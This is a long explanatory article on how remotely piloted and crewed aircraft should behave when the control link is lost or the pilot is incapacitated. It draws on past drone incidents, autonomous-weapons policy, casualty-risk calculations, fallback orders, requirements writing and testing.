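ICAO's standards for international flights cover remotely piloted aircraft flying on instruments. A new part of Annex 6, the ICAO document on aircraft operations, applies to them from 26 November 2026, the same date as the lost-link code. ICAO's separate standards for the link include the decision time after which a poor link counts as lost. States must write these standards into national law but may notify ICAO of differences, so an operator crossing a border must check both countries' rules.

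None of these rules sets one route or behaviour for every aircraft, so designers and operators still have to choose, and their choice can fail in several ways.

### A Reaper that followed an old route

The best-documented failure involved an MQ-9A Reaper on 6 May 2017. One crew flew the mission through a satellite, and a second crew, near the airfield, used a direct radio link for the landing. Each crew had its own lost-link route, so the landing crew had to replace the mission crew's route with its own when it took over at 20:03 UTC.

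The landing pilot tried to send the new route less than two minutes later. His display briefly showed a message that the route was transmitting, but the aircraft did not store the route. He later changed the route's starting point on his own screen and told the crew the route was good. The manufacturer reviewed the data and found that no new route had reached the aircraft.

At 20:25 another Reaper, transmitting at high power on the ground, drowned out the downlink. The crew switched off the uplink, as the checklist required. Their Reaper climbed past 12,500 feet and left the airfield with its landing gear down, following the mission crew's old route.

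Three ordinary working practices then made recovery harder:

- The first points on the old route switched off the aircraft's direct downlink transmitters, so the landing crew could not see it.
- The landing crew had turned off the satellite modem early to free the mission crew for other work. Nobody could turn it back on without an uplink.
- The mission crew had left points on the route that the aircraft had already passed, so it turned back towards the mission area before heading home.

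The Reaper did not have enough fuel for that journey. It crashed two hours and 13 minutes after losing its downlink, at a cost of about $10.3 million. The U.S. Air Force reported no injuries or damage to civilian property.

The aircraft followed its stored lost-link instructions, but they were out of date because they were meant for an earlier part of the flight. Better training might have helped, but the design also made the mistake hard to see. The crew's only confirmation was a message that disappeared almost at once, and it showed only that the ground station was sending, not that the aircraft had received anything. Before the previous controller gives up control, the aircraft should send back its stored route and the crew should compare it with the one they sent.

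The aircraft could also check its own fuel. If leg i has length dᵢ, and the aircraft flies it at speed Vᵢ while burning fuel at a rate bᵢ, the route is possible only when

Σ (dᵢ / Vᵢ)·bᵢ + reserve ≤ fuel remaining.

Suppose a drone has 170 kilograms of fuel, burns 60 kilograms an hour and flies at 180 knots. A route of 600 nautical miles needs 200 kilograms before any reserve. The drone should reject that route while the link is still working and warn the pilot. If the link has already failed, it should switch to a shorter route that the planners have approved.

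### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight. According to FlightGlobal, it was programmed to return to base. Instead, it flew about 23 miles the other way, into restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reported that it was about 40 miles from the city.

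The operators took about half an hour to regain control of the helicopter, and the military nearly sent fighters to intercept it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters nearly sent to intercept runaway drone that veered off course last*. The operators regained control after moving to another ground control station.

The helicopter had a sensible lost-link rule but did not follow it. The Navy blamed a software anomaly, and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an unfortunate action by a user contributed. These accounts rest on Navy statements rather than a published investigation, and they don't explain how the two causes combined. A simulator test should include both, by breaking the link just after an operator makes a plausible mistake. The recovery also suggests that crews should keep a second ground station ready, since the first may be contributing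 to the failure.

### The Shadow that flew to Colorado

On 31 January 2017, a US Army RQ-7B Shadow, a 450-pound surveillance drone, lost its link soon after leaving Fort Huachuca in Arizona. Ground crews searched nearby, and the Army concluded that the drone had probably broken up. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found it in a tree near Denver, about 630 miles away.

The Shadow's software could send it back to its launch point if it lost its link. Scharre thought this function might have failed, leaving the drone on its last heading. The radar track complicates that explanation, because it shows the drone flying east into New Mexico and then turning sharply north.

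The 77-mile range in the specifications was the reach of the ground station's radio, not the distance the aircraft could fly. It covered about 400 miles in the first five hours and ten minutes, an average of 77 miles an hour. At that speed the remaining 232 miles would have taken another three hours, so the whole flight fits within the aircraft's nine-hour endurance.

The Army was still investigating when Stars and Stripes described the flight, and had not given a cause. The drone most likely had a suitable rule and did not carry it out, but a wrong setting before launch would look similar from the ground. Either way, the search shows why an operator should not assume that a missing aircraft has crashed nearby. At 77 miles an hour, an aircraft with nine hours of fuel could fly nearly 700 miles, and controllers across that distance may need a warning.

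### The Reaper over Afghanistan

In September 2009, an American fighter attacked an armed MQ-9 that was heading for Tajikistan. There is even less evidence of how this aircraft was programmed to respond to a lost link. A working route home should not have led across the border. The rule may have been missing or wrong, or the aircraft may have failed to follow it, and the public accounts do not settle which. The aircraft would also be expected to keep its course by default if no stored response had started.

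According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the missile hit the Reaper's engine, after which a controller regained the link and crashed the drone on purpose. A lost link can therefore come back very late, even on a badly damaged aircraft. The receiver should stay powered and keep searching for a signal all the way down, so that a pilot can still steer away from a house or a road.

But the link may not return. The U.S. Air Force lost an MQ-1B Predator on 4 September 2017 after its link failed, and investigators could not explain why crews never regained the link. Drones also crash for other reasons. A Washington Post investigation, carried in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *War zones* (2014), found more than 400 major crashes of large American military drones since 2001, with causes that included mechanical breakdowns, bad weather and human error.

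### Uncrewed wingmen whose leader is gone

Air forces are developing uncrewed jets that a fighter pilot can direct in flight. The first two prototypes of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, flew in 2025. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat has been flying in Australia since 2021. In a test in December 2025, an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft took control of a Ghost Bat after take-off, and the drone destroyed a target with a missile while working with a crewed fighter, so control of such an aircraft can pass between people in different places. What these aircraft would do if the pilot directing them ejected or died does not appear to be public.

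The wingman may not detect that the fighter's pilot is no longer in control. If the fighter explodes, its radio stops and the wingman detects a lost link as usual. If the pilot faints, the radio keeps working and the fighter may fly on. A wingman set to stay beside its leader would follow the fighter, even with its pilot unconscious or gone, until one of the aircraft ran out of fuel or hit the ground.

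When the pilot ejects, the fighter should therefore send its wingmen a short "controller lost" message. An F-35 must send this before it erases its secure communications. If the pilot is unconscious, the wingmen can use the same trigger as the fighter, such as an automatic pull-up followed by no control input. The wingmen should then stop using the fighter as their guide and keep a safe distance from it.

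The next step is to find another controller. Planners can rank the candidates before take-off: a second fighter pilot, an operator in a radar aircraft, then a ground station. The new controller must accept the wingman explicitly, or two people may each believe that the other is controlling it. In the 2017 Reaper accident, control passed to the landing crew while the old route stayed in the aircraft. To prevent this, a wingman should not complete a handover until it has received the new controller's lost-link route and sent it back for checking. The old link should stay on until then.

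Pilot workload limits this plan. If two fighter pilots each direct two wingmen and one pilot is lost, the other must direct all four while still facing whatever killed or disabled the first. If tests show that a pilot can supervise at most three, one wingman must go to another controller or return home, and the mission plan should specify which in advance.

Going home is the simplest choice when nobody accepts control, and probably the right one in training. In combat, however, an enemy with a good jammer could send every wingman home. Continuing the mission avoids that, but leaves an armed aircraft in the fight with nobody directing it. A compromise is for the wingmen to withdraw to a holding area over friendly territory, wait there for a set time and then return to base. Several may lose the same controller at once and follow the same route, so they need to fly at different heights, perhaps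 1,000 feet apart. Friendly air defence crews also need to know the route, or they may mistake a returning wingman for an attacker.

### Why weapons need their own rule

The main reason to write separate rules for an aircraft and its weapons is that the aircraft must still act after it loses its link, while the weapons can stay inactive.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, according to War on the Rocks, but it sets conditions. Semi-autonomous weapons are supposed to engage only targets a person has selected. Under the directive's 2012 wording, if communications with such a weapon on an unmanned platform degrade or fail, the system must not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

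The department reissued the directive in 2023 and, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), kept the old definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A drone that began choosing targets when its link failed would meet that definition. With some exceptions, it would need approval from senior officials before development and again before entering service, even if its designer called the behaviour a communications backup.

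The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator, and without a link it can only end the engagement. The directive lists jamming, spoofing (false signals) and degraded communications as possible causes of failure, so designers have to expect an enemy to attack the link.

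These rules leave a difficult case, in which the link fails after an operator has selected a vehicle as a target but before the drone has fired. The 2012 clause would allow the drone to continue the attack, because a person had chosen the target. But a bus may have pulled up beside the vehicle since then, and the operator can no longer call off the attack. There may be no better option than to let a missile already in flight continue, but a drone that has not fired can hold its missile. The stricter rule, which forbids any new weapon release after the link is lost, is safer.

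If drones must always hold fire after losing their link, an enemy could disarm them by jamming. This matters because the American military is preparing for combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Commanders who want a drone to attack under those conditions should openly seek approval for an autonomous weapon, with limits on its targets, area and time. The flight software should never permit an attack merely because the link was lost.

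The table shows how the two rules could work for an aircraft without that approval.

| Event | Flight | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Link breaks | Continue briefly and wait | Block any new release at once |
| Break outlasts the waiting time | Start the lost-link sequence | Stay blocked and make weapons safe |
| Link returns | Pilot may take over immediately | Stay blocked until the operator checks the situation and authorises use again |
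| Another controller takes over | Accept a new route and confirm it | Cancel earlier target selections |
| Nobody regains control | Land or terminate | Stay safe throughout |

The first row shows why one timer cannot serve both purposes. A 30-second wait prevents many needless diversions, but a drone could release a missile in the first second of that wait. Separate circuits also protect the weapons from faults in the flight software, such as the one that sent the Fire Scout towards Washington. The weapon circuit should require a current, authenticated permission to fire, so that a broken wire or a crashed computer leaves the weapons blocked.

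## Choose between the options with a worked comparison

A designer can compare holding course, landing on a runway and ditching by estimating how many people each would kill.

### Whose interests come first

The designer should rank the interests at stake before calculating anything. Otherwise, a large enough sum of money could justify almost any risk. A reasonable order is people aboard, people on the ground, people in other aircraft, the aircraft itself, its secrets, and finally the cost of the clean-up.

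The top three items on the list are all human lives, and a life counts the same in each, so the designer adds up the expected deaths in all three groups. People aboard come first on the list because the designer knows roughly how many there are and because most of them will die if nothing works.

The American rules for commercial rocket launches, in eCFR's *Safety criteria*, similarly set separate limits for risks to people and property. A launch may carry no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a casualty for any individual member of the public, and no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling a critical asset.

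Putting lives before property works better with a limit on risk to people than as an absolute rule, because nobody would throw away a $100 million jet to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk to a passer-by. Options above the limit are ruled out whatever they save, and the value of the aircraft can decide between the rest. A possible figure for the limit comes from the launch rules, which generally require operators to set their abort limits so that no foreseeable failure leads to more than 0.01 expected casualties in areas they do not control.

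### Moving risk from one person to another

Philosophers have discussed a version of this choice for decades. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) mentions a pilot who must decide whether to steer a crashing aeroplane towards a less inhabited area. She then considers the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer away from five men on one track but will hit one man on another. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man. Yet they would not let a judge have an innocent man executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages, although the numbers are the same.

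The doctrine of double effect explains the difference by intention. The driver foresees that a man will die but does not need him to, and would be glad if he escaped, whereas the judge's plan works only if his victim dies. Foot came to prefer another explanation, that the duty not to injure people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody on either track and so should injure as few people as possible, but the judge would be injuring one person to help others.

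An empty jet is like the tram. It will come down somewhere, so steering it towards fewer people is right on either explanation.

Flying towards a runway beside a town to save the people aboard is harder to justify. This may be a case of helping passengers by endangering bystanders, and Foot regards such cases as open to dispute. But a designer also has a duty not to injure the passengers, who are in danger because of a machine the designer built. On that view, the duties to passengers and bystanders are of the same kind, and the designer should again choose the option with the fewest deaths. Others would give bystanders extra weight because the passengers chose to fly and benefit from the flight. The German ruling on shooting down aircraft concerns the reverse case, and rejects killing innocent people aboard to protect those below.

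A default that always steers towards the same thinly populated valley keeps the total risk low but unfairly puts all of it on a few families. A separate limit on the risk to each individual, like the one in the launch rules, protects them. The designer can also use several crash areas, or one where nobody lives.

### The casualty formula

The expected number of deaths on the ground is

E = P · D · A · F,

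where P is the chance of a crash, D the number of people per square kilometre, A the area struck in square kilometres, and F the share of the people in that area who die. If the aircraft crosses different kinds of country, the designer works out E for each stretch and adds the results.

The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles Rationale and Methodology Supplement* (2001) gives nearly the same formula for drones on American test ranges. It splits F into the chance that a person who is hit will die, which analysts usually set at 1, and a shelter factor, which runs from 0 if buildings and vehicles protect everybody to 1 if everybody is in the open.

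P is hard to estimate for a new aircraft. According to the supplement, 300 flight hours without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is at most one in 100 hours. D usually comes from a census, which can be years out of date and averages a crowded school with the fields around it. D also changes with the season, since a beach that is empty in January may be packed in July.

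A depends on how the aircraft hits the ground. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) models the strip that a crashing drone sweeps clear. For aircraft more than eight metres across, its area is

A = 2r(g + s) + πr²,

where r is half the wingspan plus 0.3 metres for a person's body. The distance g is how far the aircraft travels while it is below head height, and s is how far it then slides before it has too little energy to kill. At the model's standard impact angle of 35 degrees, g is only 2.6 metres. At five degrees it would be about 21.

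For a four-tonne aircraft with a 16-metre wingspan and a top cruising speed of 90 metres a second, this formula gives about 2,850 square metres. EASA also publishes a simpler table, which assigns 6,500 square metres to every aircraft between eight and 20 metres across, more than twice the formula's result for this aircraft.

### Where safety rules use such estimates

The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) requires fewer than one expected casualty per million flight hours, unless the range can keep the drone over unpopulated land. The 2001 supplement traces this limit to the record of US Navy aircraft, which killed an average of 1.8 people on the ground per million flight hours between 1980 and 1998. To meet the limit, drones must therefore do somewhat better than crewed naval aircraft did.

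If a drone crashes once every 100,000 hours and each crash kills everyone within an area of 6,500 square metres, the drone meets the limit only over land with fewer than about 15 people per square kilometre.

European drone rules apply the same reasoning through a table of risk classes. In the version in CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class*, an aircraft up to 20 metres across is in class 5 over land with fewer than five people per square kilometre. Each tenfold increase in that limit adds one class, reaching class 9 for densities below 50,000 people per square kilometre. The same aircraft is in class 3 over ground that the operator controls.

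None of these figures covers mid-air collisions. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis of the proposed American drone rule by the think tank CSIS, argues that ground risk and air-collision risk are separate problems. For example, an empty marsh may lie under the approach to a busy airport. The test ranges and the launch rules both set separate criteria for protecting other aircraft.

### What the F-35B's wreckage implies

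The jet that crashed in South Carolina in 2023 left an oblong debris field 1,800 feet long and at most 300 feet wide, according to the U.S. Marine Corps investigation. A field of that size covers at most 0.05 square kilometres, but the investigation's findings on the clean-up put the scattered debris at about 40 acres, or 0.16 square kilometres.

The table uses 0.05 square kilometres. The densities and the 30 per cent death rate are assumptions. The death rate allows for gaps between the pieces and for people indoors.

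| Where the jet crashes | People per square kilometre | People in the debris field | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea with a few boats | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
| Farmland | 12 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Town | 1,000 | 50 | 15 |

If people were scattered at random over the farmland, a debris field containing 0.6 people on average would have nobody in it 55 per cent of the time. People actually cluster in houses, which makes that even more likely. So it is not surprising that the crash hurt nobody, but we shouldn't expect the same result near a town.

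The debris field is nearly eight times as large as the 6,500 square metres in EASA's table. The jet hit the trees fast and at a low angle, which spreads wreckage a long way, and much of the ground between the pieces was untouched. If everyone in the smaller area died, the farmland figure would be 0.08 deaths instead of 0.18.

### An empty fighter near a coast

Suppose the pilot of a single-seat fighter has ejected a few miles inland and the jet can still fly. All the figures below are illustrative assumptions.

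If the jet holds its course, it has a 50 per cent chance of ending in the sea, a 45 per cent chance of hitting farmland and a 5 per cent chance of hitting a town. The expected number of deaths is

0.5 × 0.0006 + 0.45 × 0.18 + 0.05 × 15 = 0.83.

The town accounts for 90 per cent of this, even though the jet will probably miss it. A 5 per cent chance of hitting a town is consistent with the record of the pilotless F-106, MiG-23 and F-35B, which killed one person between them. If each flight had that chance, there would be an 86 per cent chance that none of the three hit a town.

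If the jet turns toward the sea to ditch, it gets there 99 times in 100. Otherwise it crashes as if it had held its course. The expected number of deaths is therefore 0.01 × 0.83 + 0.99 × 0.0006, or about 0.009.

If the aircraft flies to an inland runway with 200 people per square kilometre under the approach, a failed landing kills three people on average. With a landing success rate of q, the expected number of deaths is 3(1 − q). Landing is safer than holding course if q exceeds 72 per cent, but safer than ditching only if q exceeds 99.7 per cent.

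The size of the debris field and the death rate do not affect that last figure, because they apply equally to both options and cancel out. What remains is

q = 1 − D₁ / D₂,

where D₁ is the average density where the jet comes down if it tries to ditch, including the times it never reaches the sea, and D₂ is the density where it comes down if the landing fails. Here they are about 0.6 and 200. The formula is therefore more reliable for ranking options than for predicting deaths, as long as the jet hits the ground in much the same way in each.

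A cost-benefit analysis could support the opposite conclusion. At a success rate of 95 per cent, trying to land saves an average of $95 million worth of aircraft and adds an average of 0.14 deaths. If preventing a death is valued at $14 million, those deaths count for only about $2 million. Supporters of landing could add that $95 million might save several lives if the government spent it on hospitals, but nobody has promised to spend it that way, and the people under the approach path would bear the risk.

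The air force can avoid most of this conflict by choosing a different runway. If the approach is over water and only five people per square kilometre are exposed, a failed landing kills 0.075 people on average. Landing is then safer than ditching if more than 88 per cent of landings succeed, and it meets the limit of 0.01 expected casualties if more than 87 per cent do. Demonstrating a success rate of 88 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take 24 test landings without a failure, whereas demonstrating 99.7 per cent would take about 1,000.

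A fleet-wide limit on deaths per flight hour would not show this difference between the options. If fighters lose their pilots in this way once in a million flight hours, holding course causes 0.83 deaths per million hours. That is within the test ranges' limit for drones, even though ditching would prevent nearly all of those deaths.

### A pilot and four passengers

Now suppose the pilot of a small turboprop has a stroke with four passengers aboard. The aircraft can reach either a runway or the sea. A crash would hit an area of 6,500 square metres and kill 30 per cent of the people there. Again, the survival and success rates are assumptions.

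| Option | Deaths aboard | Deaths on the ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding course, with a 10 per cent chance that somebody recovers control | 4.5 | 0.09 | 4.6 |
| Ditching, with half of those aboard surviving | 2.5 | Almost none | 2.5 |
| Runway, with a 90 per cent success rate | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

The ground figures are based on assumed densities of 50 people per square kilometre along the course and 200 under the approach. A failed landing kills all five people aboard and an average of 0.4 on the ground, so the total for the runway is 5.4(1 − q). The runway has a lower total than holding course when q is above 15 per cent, and a lower total than ditching when q is above 54 per cent.

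Five successful test landings in a row would be enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system lands successfully at least 54 per cent of the time. A system may therefore be well worth having in an aircraft full of people even if it is too unreliable for an empty fighter.

The ethical disagreement makes little difference here. Landing is safer than holding course for people on the ground as well as those aboard. Compared with ditching, landing saves two people aboard and adds 0.04 deaths on the ground, so it is the better choice unless a bystander's life counts for more than 50 passengers' lives. If 20,000 people live under the approach, landing exposes each of them to an extra risk of death of about two in a million during such an emergency, and cuts the risk for each person aboard from 50 per cent to 10.

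The answer could change if the system were less reliable and the city busier. If a failed landing killed ten people on the ground and 90 per cent of landings succeeded, landing would cause an average of 1.5 deaths, including one bystander's. That is still fewer deaths than ditching would cause, but anyone who gives a bystander's life more than twice the weight of a passenger's would choose to ditch. A designer can usually avoid that choice by sending the aircraft to a quieter airport.

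### An uncrewed cargo aircraft inland

Suppose a cargo drone of the same size loses its link over farmland and small towns, far from the sea. If it holds its course until the fuel runs out, it crashes in an area with an average of 50 people per square kilometre and kills 0.1 people on average. If it flies to the coast to ditch, it has a 2 per cent chance of crashing on the way, which gives an average of about 0.002 deaths. If it tries to land on a country runway with 100 people per square kilometre under the approach, and succeeds with probability q, the average is 0.2(1 − q) deaths. Landing is therefore safer than holding course if q is above 50 per cent, and safer than ditching if q is above 99 per cent.

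The fighter would struggle to reach such a rate, but the drone may already have done so, because it lands itself at the end of every ordinary flight. At two flights a day, it would take about five months to complete the 299 successful landings that support a figure of 99 per cent. Some of those landings should take place with the link switched off, because a remote pilot can correct small errors on ordinary flights but not after the link is lost.

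Other aircraft matter more in this case than in the other two because the risk on the ground is so low. Suppose the route to the runway has a one-in-100,000 chance of a collision with an airliner carrying 180 people. That adds 0.0018 expected deaths, nearly as many as ditching causes and nine times as many as a landing that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. The drone should therefore use a runway away from airline routes, even if that runway is farther.

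### Fallback orders

These results give each aircraft a fallback order, the ranked list of behaviours it tries when the preferred one is impossible.

| Aircraft | Preferred | If that is impossible | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty fighter near a coast | Land on a runway with an approach over water, if the jet passes its landing check | Ditch in an offshore area clear of boats | Crash on the emptiest land within reach |
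| Pilot and four passengers | Land at the airport that gets the pilot to a doctor soonest | Use the aircraft's parachute, if it has one, or ditch under power near rescuers | Touch down as slowly as possible on open ground |
| Uncrewed cargo aircraft inland | Land on a quiet country runway | Land on another runway with few people nearby | End the flight over a crash area chosen beforehand |

The fighter should attempt a runway landing only after tests have shown that jets which pass the check succeed often enough. Until then, ditching should be its first choice.

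The table omits holding course because it was the worst option in all three cases. Holding course is still useful for a short time, since an unconscious pilot may wake or a lost link may return. The cargo aircraft could in principle head for the sea, but a nearby crash area is better if it is just as empty, because the aircraft flies over fewer people to reach it.

The designer should test each entry from every part of the planned route. The 2001 supplement includes useful questions for this, such as whether the path to the landing place crosses populated areas or high ground, whether the aircraft can reach a ditching site from any point on the route, and how anyone knows that the site will be clear of people. It also warns that land with few inhabitants may contain a fuel depot, a weapons store or old munitions that would prevent recovery of the wreck.

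### Fuel, damage, weather and war

An aircraft has fewer options as it burns fuel. Suppose the empty fighter has fuel for 30 minutes, with a runway 20 minutes away and the offshore area eight minutes away in the opposite direction. After t minutes of flying towards the runway, it needs t + 8 minutes to reach the offshore area and has 30 − t minutes of fuel left. These are equal at 11 minutes, so it must finish its landing check by then if it is still to be able to turn back. The real limit is earlier, because the turn and the check both use fuel.

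Damage makes a long flight more dangerous, even one that ends at sea. Crashing the fighter on nearby farmland would cause about 0.19 expected deaths, allowing for a 1 per cent chance that it misses the chosen fields. The farmland is the safer choice if the chance of failing to reach the sea is above about 22 per cent. Similarly, the launch rules require operators to design their termination limits to avoid an abort that would put the public at more risk than continued flight.

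Strong crosswinds and ice make a landing less likely to succeed, but a storm at sea may reduce the chance of surviving a ditching even more. If only 20 per cent of the five people aboard the turboprop would survive ditching in high waves, four would die, and a runway is better as long as the landing has more than a 26 per cent chance of success.

In wartime, the nearest runway may be cratered, full of other aircraft or in enemy hands. An unmodified search for the nearest suitable airport could deliver an intact fighter to the enemy, so planners have to remove such airports from the database before each mission. They may also rank protecting secrets above saving the aircraft, and send an empty jet to deep water instead of a friendly but exposed airfield. But they should not put secrets before the safety of civilians on either side of the border. A commander who believes losing a secret would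 lead to deaths should estimate how many and add them to the comparison, where others can question the figure.

### When the sums cannot decide

The designer should repeat each calculation with the lowest and highest plausible value of every input. If the same option is best every time, the uncertainty does not affect the choice. For the turboprop, landing on a runway is better than ditching whether the landing succeeds 70 or 99 per cent of the time.

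The fighter with a runway beside the water is a closer case. Suppose engineers can only estimate that landing succeeds 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and that the jet fails to reach the sea 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Landing then causes between 0.004 and 0.015 deaths, and ditching between 0.009 and 0.017. These ranges overlap, and either option could be above or below the limit of 0.01, so the limit does not settle the choice either.

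The two options differ by at most 0.013 deaths per event. If the fleet flies 100,000 hours a year and has one such event per million hours, the wrong choice would cause, on average, one extra death in more than 700 years. It is then reasonable to choose based on the jet's value and to keep measuring the success rate.

When there is too little data for a calculation, the 2018 range standard allows a qualitative argument for a route that stays over sparsely populated land. A designer can make a similar argument for a crash area that people have visited and found empty.

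Averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting a stadium and killing 5,000 people adds only 0.005 expected deaths, less than the total for ditching the fighter. Few people would accept a default path over a full stadium on that basis. The launch rules address this by limiting the expected casualties from any foreseeable failure, however unlikely it is. A designer can more simply bar the default path from crossing stadiums, hospitals and chemical works, regardless of the total expected deaths.

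## Write, test and approve the chosen behaviour

Engineers need a precise requirement to build a fallback order correctly. "If the pilot is incapacitated, the aircraft shall land automatically at a suitable airport" is too vague, because two teams could build very different aircraft and both say they had met it.

### A model requirement

The table gives a fuller version for the turboprop with one pilot and four passengers. Its numbers are illustrative.

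| Part | Model requirement | What the one-sentence version leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Somebody presses the emergency button. Or the middle reading of three sensors shows cabin air as thin as at 14,000 feet for five seconds. Or nobody touches the controls or panel for ten minutes and nobody answers the prompt that follows. Nothing starts on the ground. | How a computer recognises incapacitation, and when it must do nothing |
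| Delay | Five seconds after the button. None after the pressure warning. One minute for an answer to the prompt, counted from its appearance, then a two-minute warning on the screen and by radio. | When each count begins |
| Action | Level the wings and clear all terrain by 2,000 feet. If pressure is low, descend to 10,000 feet or the lowest safe height, then prompt the pilot. If nobody answers, or somebody pressed the button, fly to the runway that gets the pilot to a doctor soonest, land and stop. | What "suitable" means, and whether the aircraft takes over from a healthy pilot wearing an oxygen mask |
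| Fallback order | Another runway within range. Then the parachute, if the aircraft has one, or ditching under power near rescuers. Then the slowest possible touchdown on open ground. If satellite navigation fails, circle until it returns or only enough fuel for the next option remains. | What happens when no airport is in reach |
| Messages | Transponder code 7700, a position report every minute, and a repeated spoken call giving the evidence of an emergency, the position, the runway and the time to landing. | Who learns of the emergency, and how much the message claims |
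| Cancellation | One press of the disconnect button returns control at once. The system announces this by radio and prompts the pilot again after one minute. | Whether a confused pilot can switch it off for good |
| End state | Stopped, with the brakes on, the engine off and instructions for opening the door on the screen. The position signal continues until a rescuer switches it off. | Whether passengers climb out beside a turning propeller |
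| Reason | The rejected options, the expected deaths for each, the data, the people who agreed and the date of the next review. | Whether anyone compared the alternatives |

The written reason protects the design from well-meant changes. An engineer who finds a five-second pause after the button is pressed may delete it to save time, unless the file records that the pause is there because passengers sometimes press the button by accident.

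Instructions can also conflict, even within one row. If a passenger presses the button at 30,000 feet and the cabin then loses pressure, the action row requires the aircraft both to fly to a runway and to descend to thicker air. The requirement has to specify which comes first, and here it should be the descent because everyone aboard needs to breathe.

The written behaviour for a fighter whose pilot has ejected needs the same eight parts, though some entries are short. Its trigger is a set of ejection signals, and its cancellation row may contain only "not possible".

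### How to test it

Ordinary automatic landing is a good model for combining simulation with flying. Under EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration*, flight tests check the simulator, which then supplies the statistics. The flights should include the strongest steady wind used in the simulation. If the applicant cannot find that much wind, it may ask EASA to accept at least four landings in at least 80 per cent of that wind speed (20 knots for a 25-knot limit), provided the system is robust enough near the limit.

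Four real landings prove very little about reliability, but they can show that a simulator is inaccurate. Suppose the simulator predicts that 95 touchdowns in 100 will be within 100 metres of the aiming point, and two of the four real touchdowns are farther away. If the simulator were right, that would happen about once in 70 such tests. The engineers should correct the simulator before they run another 10,000 landings in it.

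The next step is to inject faults at awkward moments, such as:

- a height sensor that sticks at 50 feet during the approach;
- jamming of satellite navigation two miles from the runway;
- a passenger who presses the button while a healthy pilot is about to land;
- an unconscious pilot whose hand rests on the disconnect button;
- a power failure halfway through the distress call.

Testing each of 40 faults at each of 12 moments takes 480 runs, and testing every pair of those faults at the same moments takes another 9,360. The engineers can run them all in simulation. They then repeat the worst cases on a ground rig with the aircraft's real computers, motors and wiring.

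Flight trials should begin with "landings" on an imaginary runway at a safe height of 5,000 feet. A safety pilot has a separate switch that cuts power to the system's motors, and the team tests that switch first. When the safety pilot takes over, the landing should count as a failure unless a replay of the data shows that the system would have landed safely. Leaving such landings out would make an unreliable system look good. The final trials should cover the whole sequence. Ryan reports that the certification flights for the Pilatus PC-12 Pro ran from activation through radio calls and landing to engine shutdown.

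The US Air Force could test what a fighter does after an ejection by flying one of its pilotless F-16 targets with the seat and canopy missing, since nobody could safely be aboard for such a test.

### One fault that disables both the pilot's controls and the backup

Suppose the pilot's controls and the automatic backup each fail once in 1,000 flights. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight once in a million. If a fraction β of failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance is roughly

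q² + β·q,

where q is the chance that either one fails. With q at one in 1,000 and β at only 5 per cent, they fail together about once in 20,000 flights, which is 50 times as often.

A single fault can disable several systems, which is easy to miss on a diagram that shows each system as a separate box. The F-35B's electrical fault disabled its radios, transponder and two navigation aids together. Reviewers should trace each system's power, wiring, cooling, sensors and software, and mark anything that more than one system uses. This includes software running on separate computers, because each copy contains the same errors. Reviewers should then disable each shared item on the test rig.

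The pilot and the autopilot have to share some parts, because most aircraft have only one set of control surfaces. If the elevator jams, neither can land the aircraft normally. The fallback order should therefore include something that does not need the elevator, such as a parachute.

### Disagreeing sensors, old airport data and software updates

With three sensors, the computer can use the middle reading, so one wrong value does little harm. With two, it can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong. It should then choose the response that does less harm if it is wrong, which is usually to prompt the pilot. The middle reading is wrong if two sensors fail in the same way, as airspeed probes can in ice. One of the three should therefore measure speed differently, for example from satellite navigation and an estimate of the wind.

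Airport databases normally receive an update every 28 days, and some owners fall behind. Suppose one runway in 500 closes or changes in each period. A database three updates old is then wrong about roughly 0.6 per cent of runways. An old database justifies a warning before take-off, but it is a poor reason to refuse to land when nobody aboard can fly. The system should use the old data and prefer a runway that a recent digital notice shows is open.

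A software update can change the default behaviour even if nobody edits the code that controls it. For example, a new engine program may leave slightly more thrust at idle, so that an empty jet glides into the next valley. Before each release, engineers should rerun the audit of existing behaviour with the old and new software and compare where the flights end. If an end point moves by more than a set distance, such as one kilometre, somebody should explain the change and approve the default again.

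### How authorities judge the design

American and European guidance for airliners bases the permitted failure rate on the harm a failure would do. The examples below apply this guidance to an automatic system that takes control.

| Severity | Example | Highest permitted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Pushes the nose down at 50 feet | One in a billion |
| Hazardous | Starts a turn near high ground, which the crew barely correct | One in 10 million |
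| Major | Leaves the route in busy airspace, so the crew must work hard to recover | One in 100,000 |
| Minor | Shows an unnecessary prompt | One in 1,000 |

In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The targets for small aeroplanes are less strict. For the lightest ones, American guidance permits a catastrophic failure once in a million hours.

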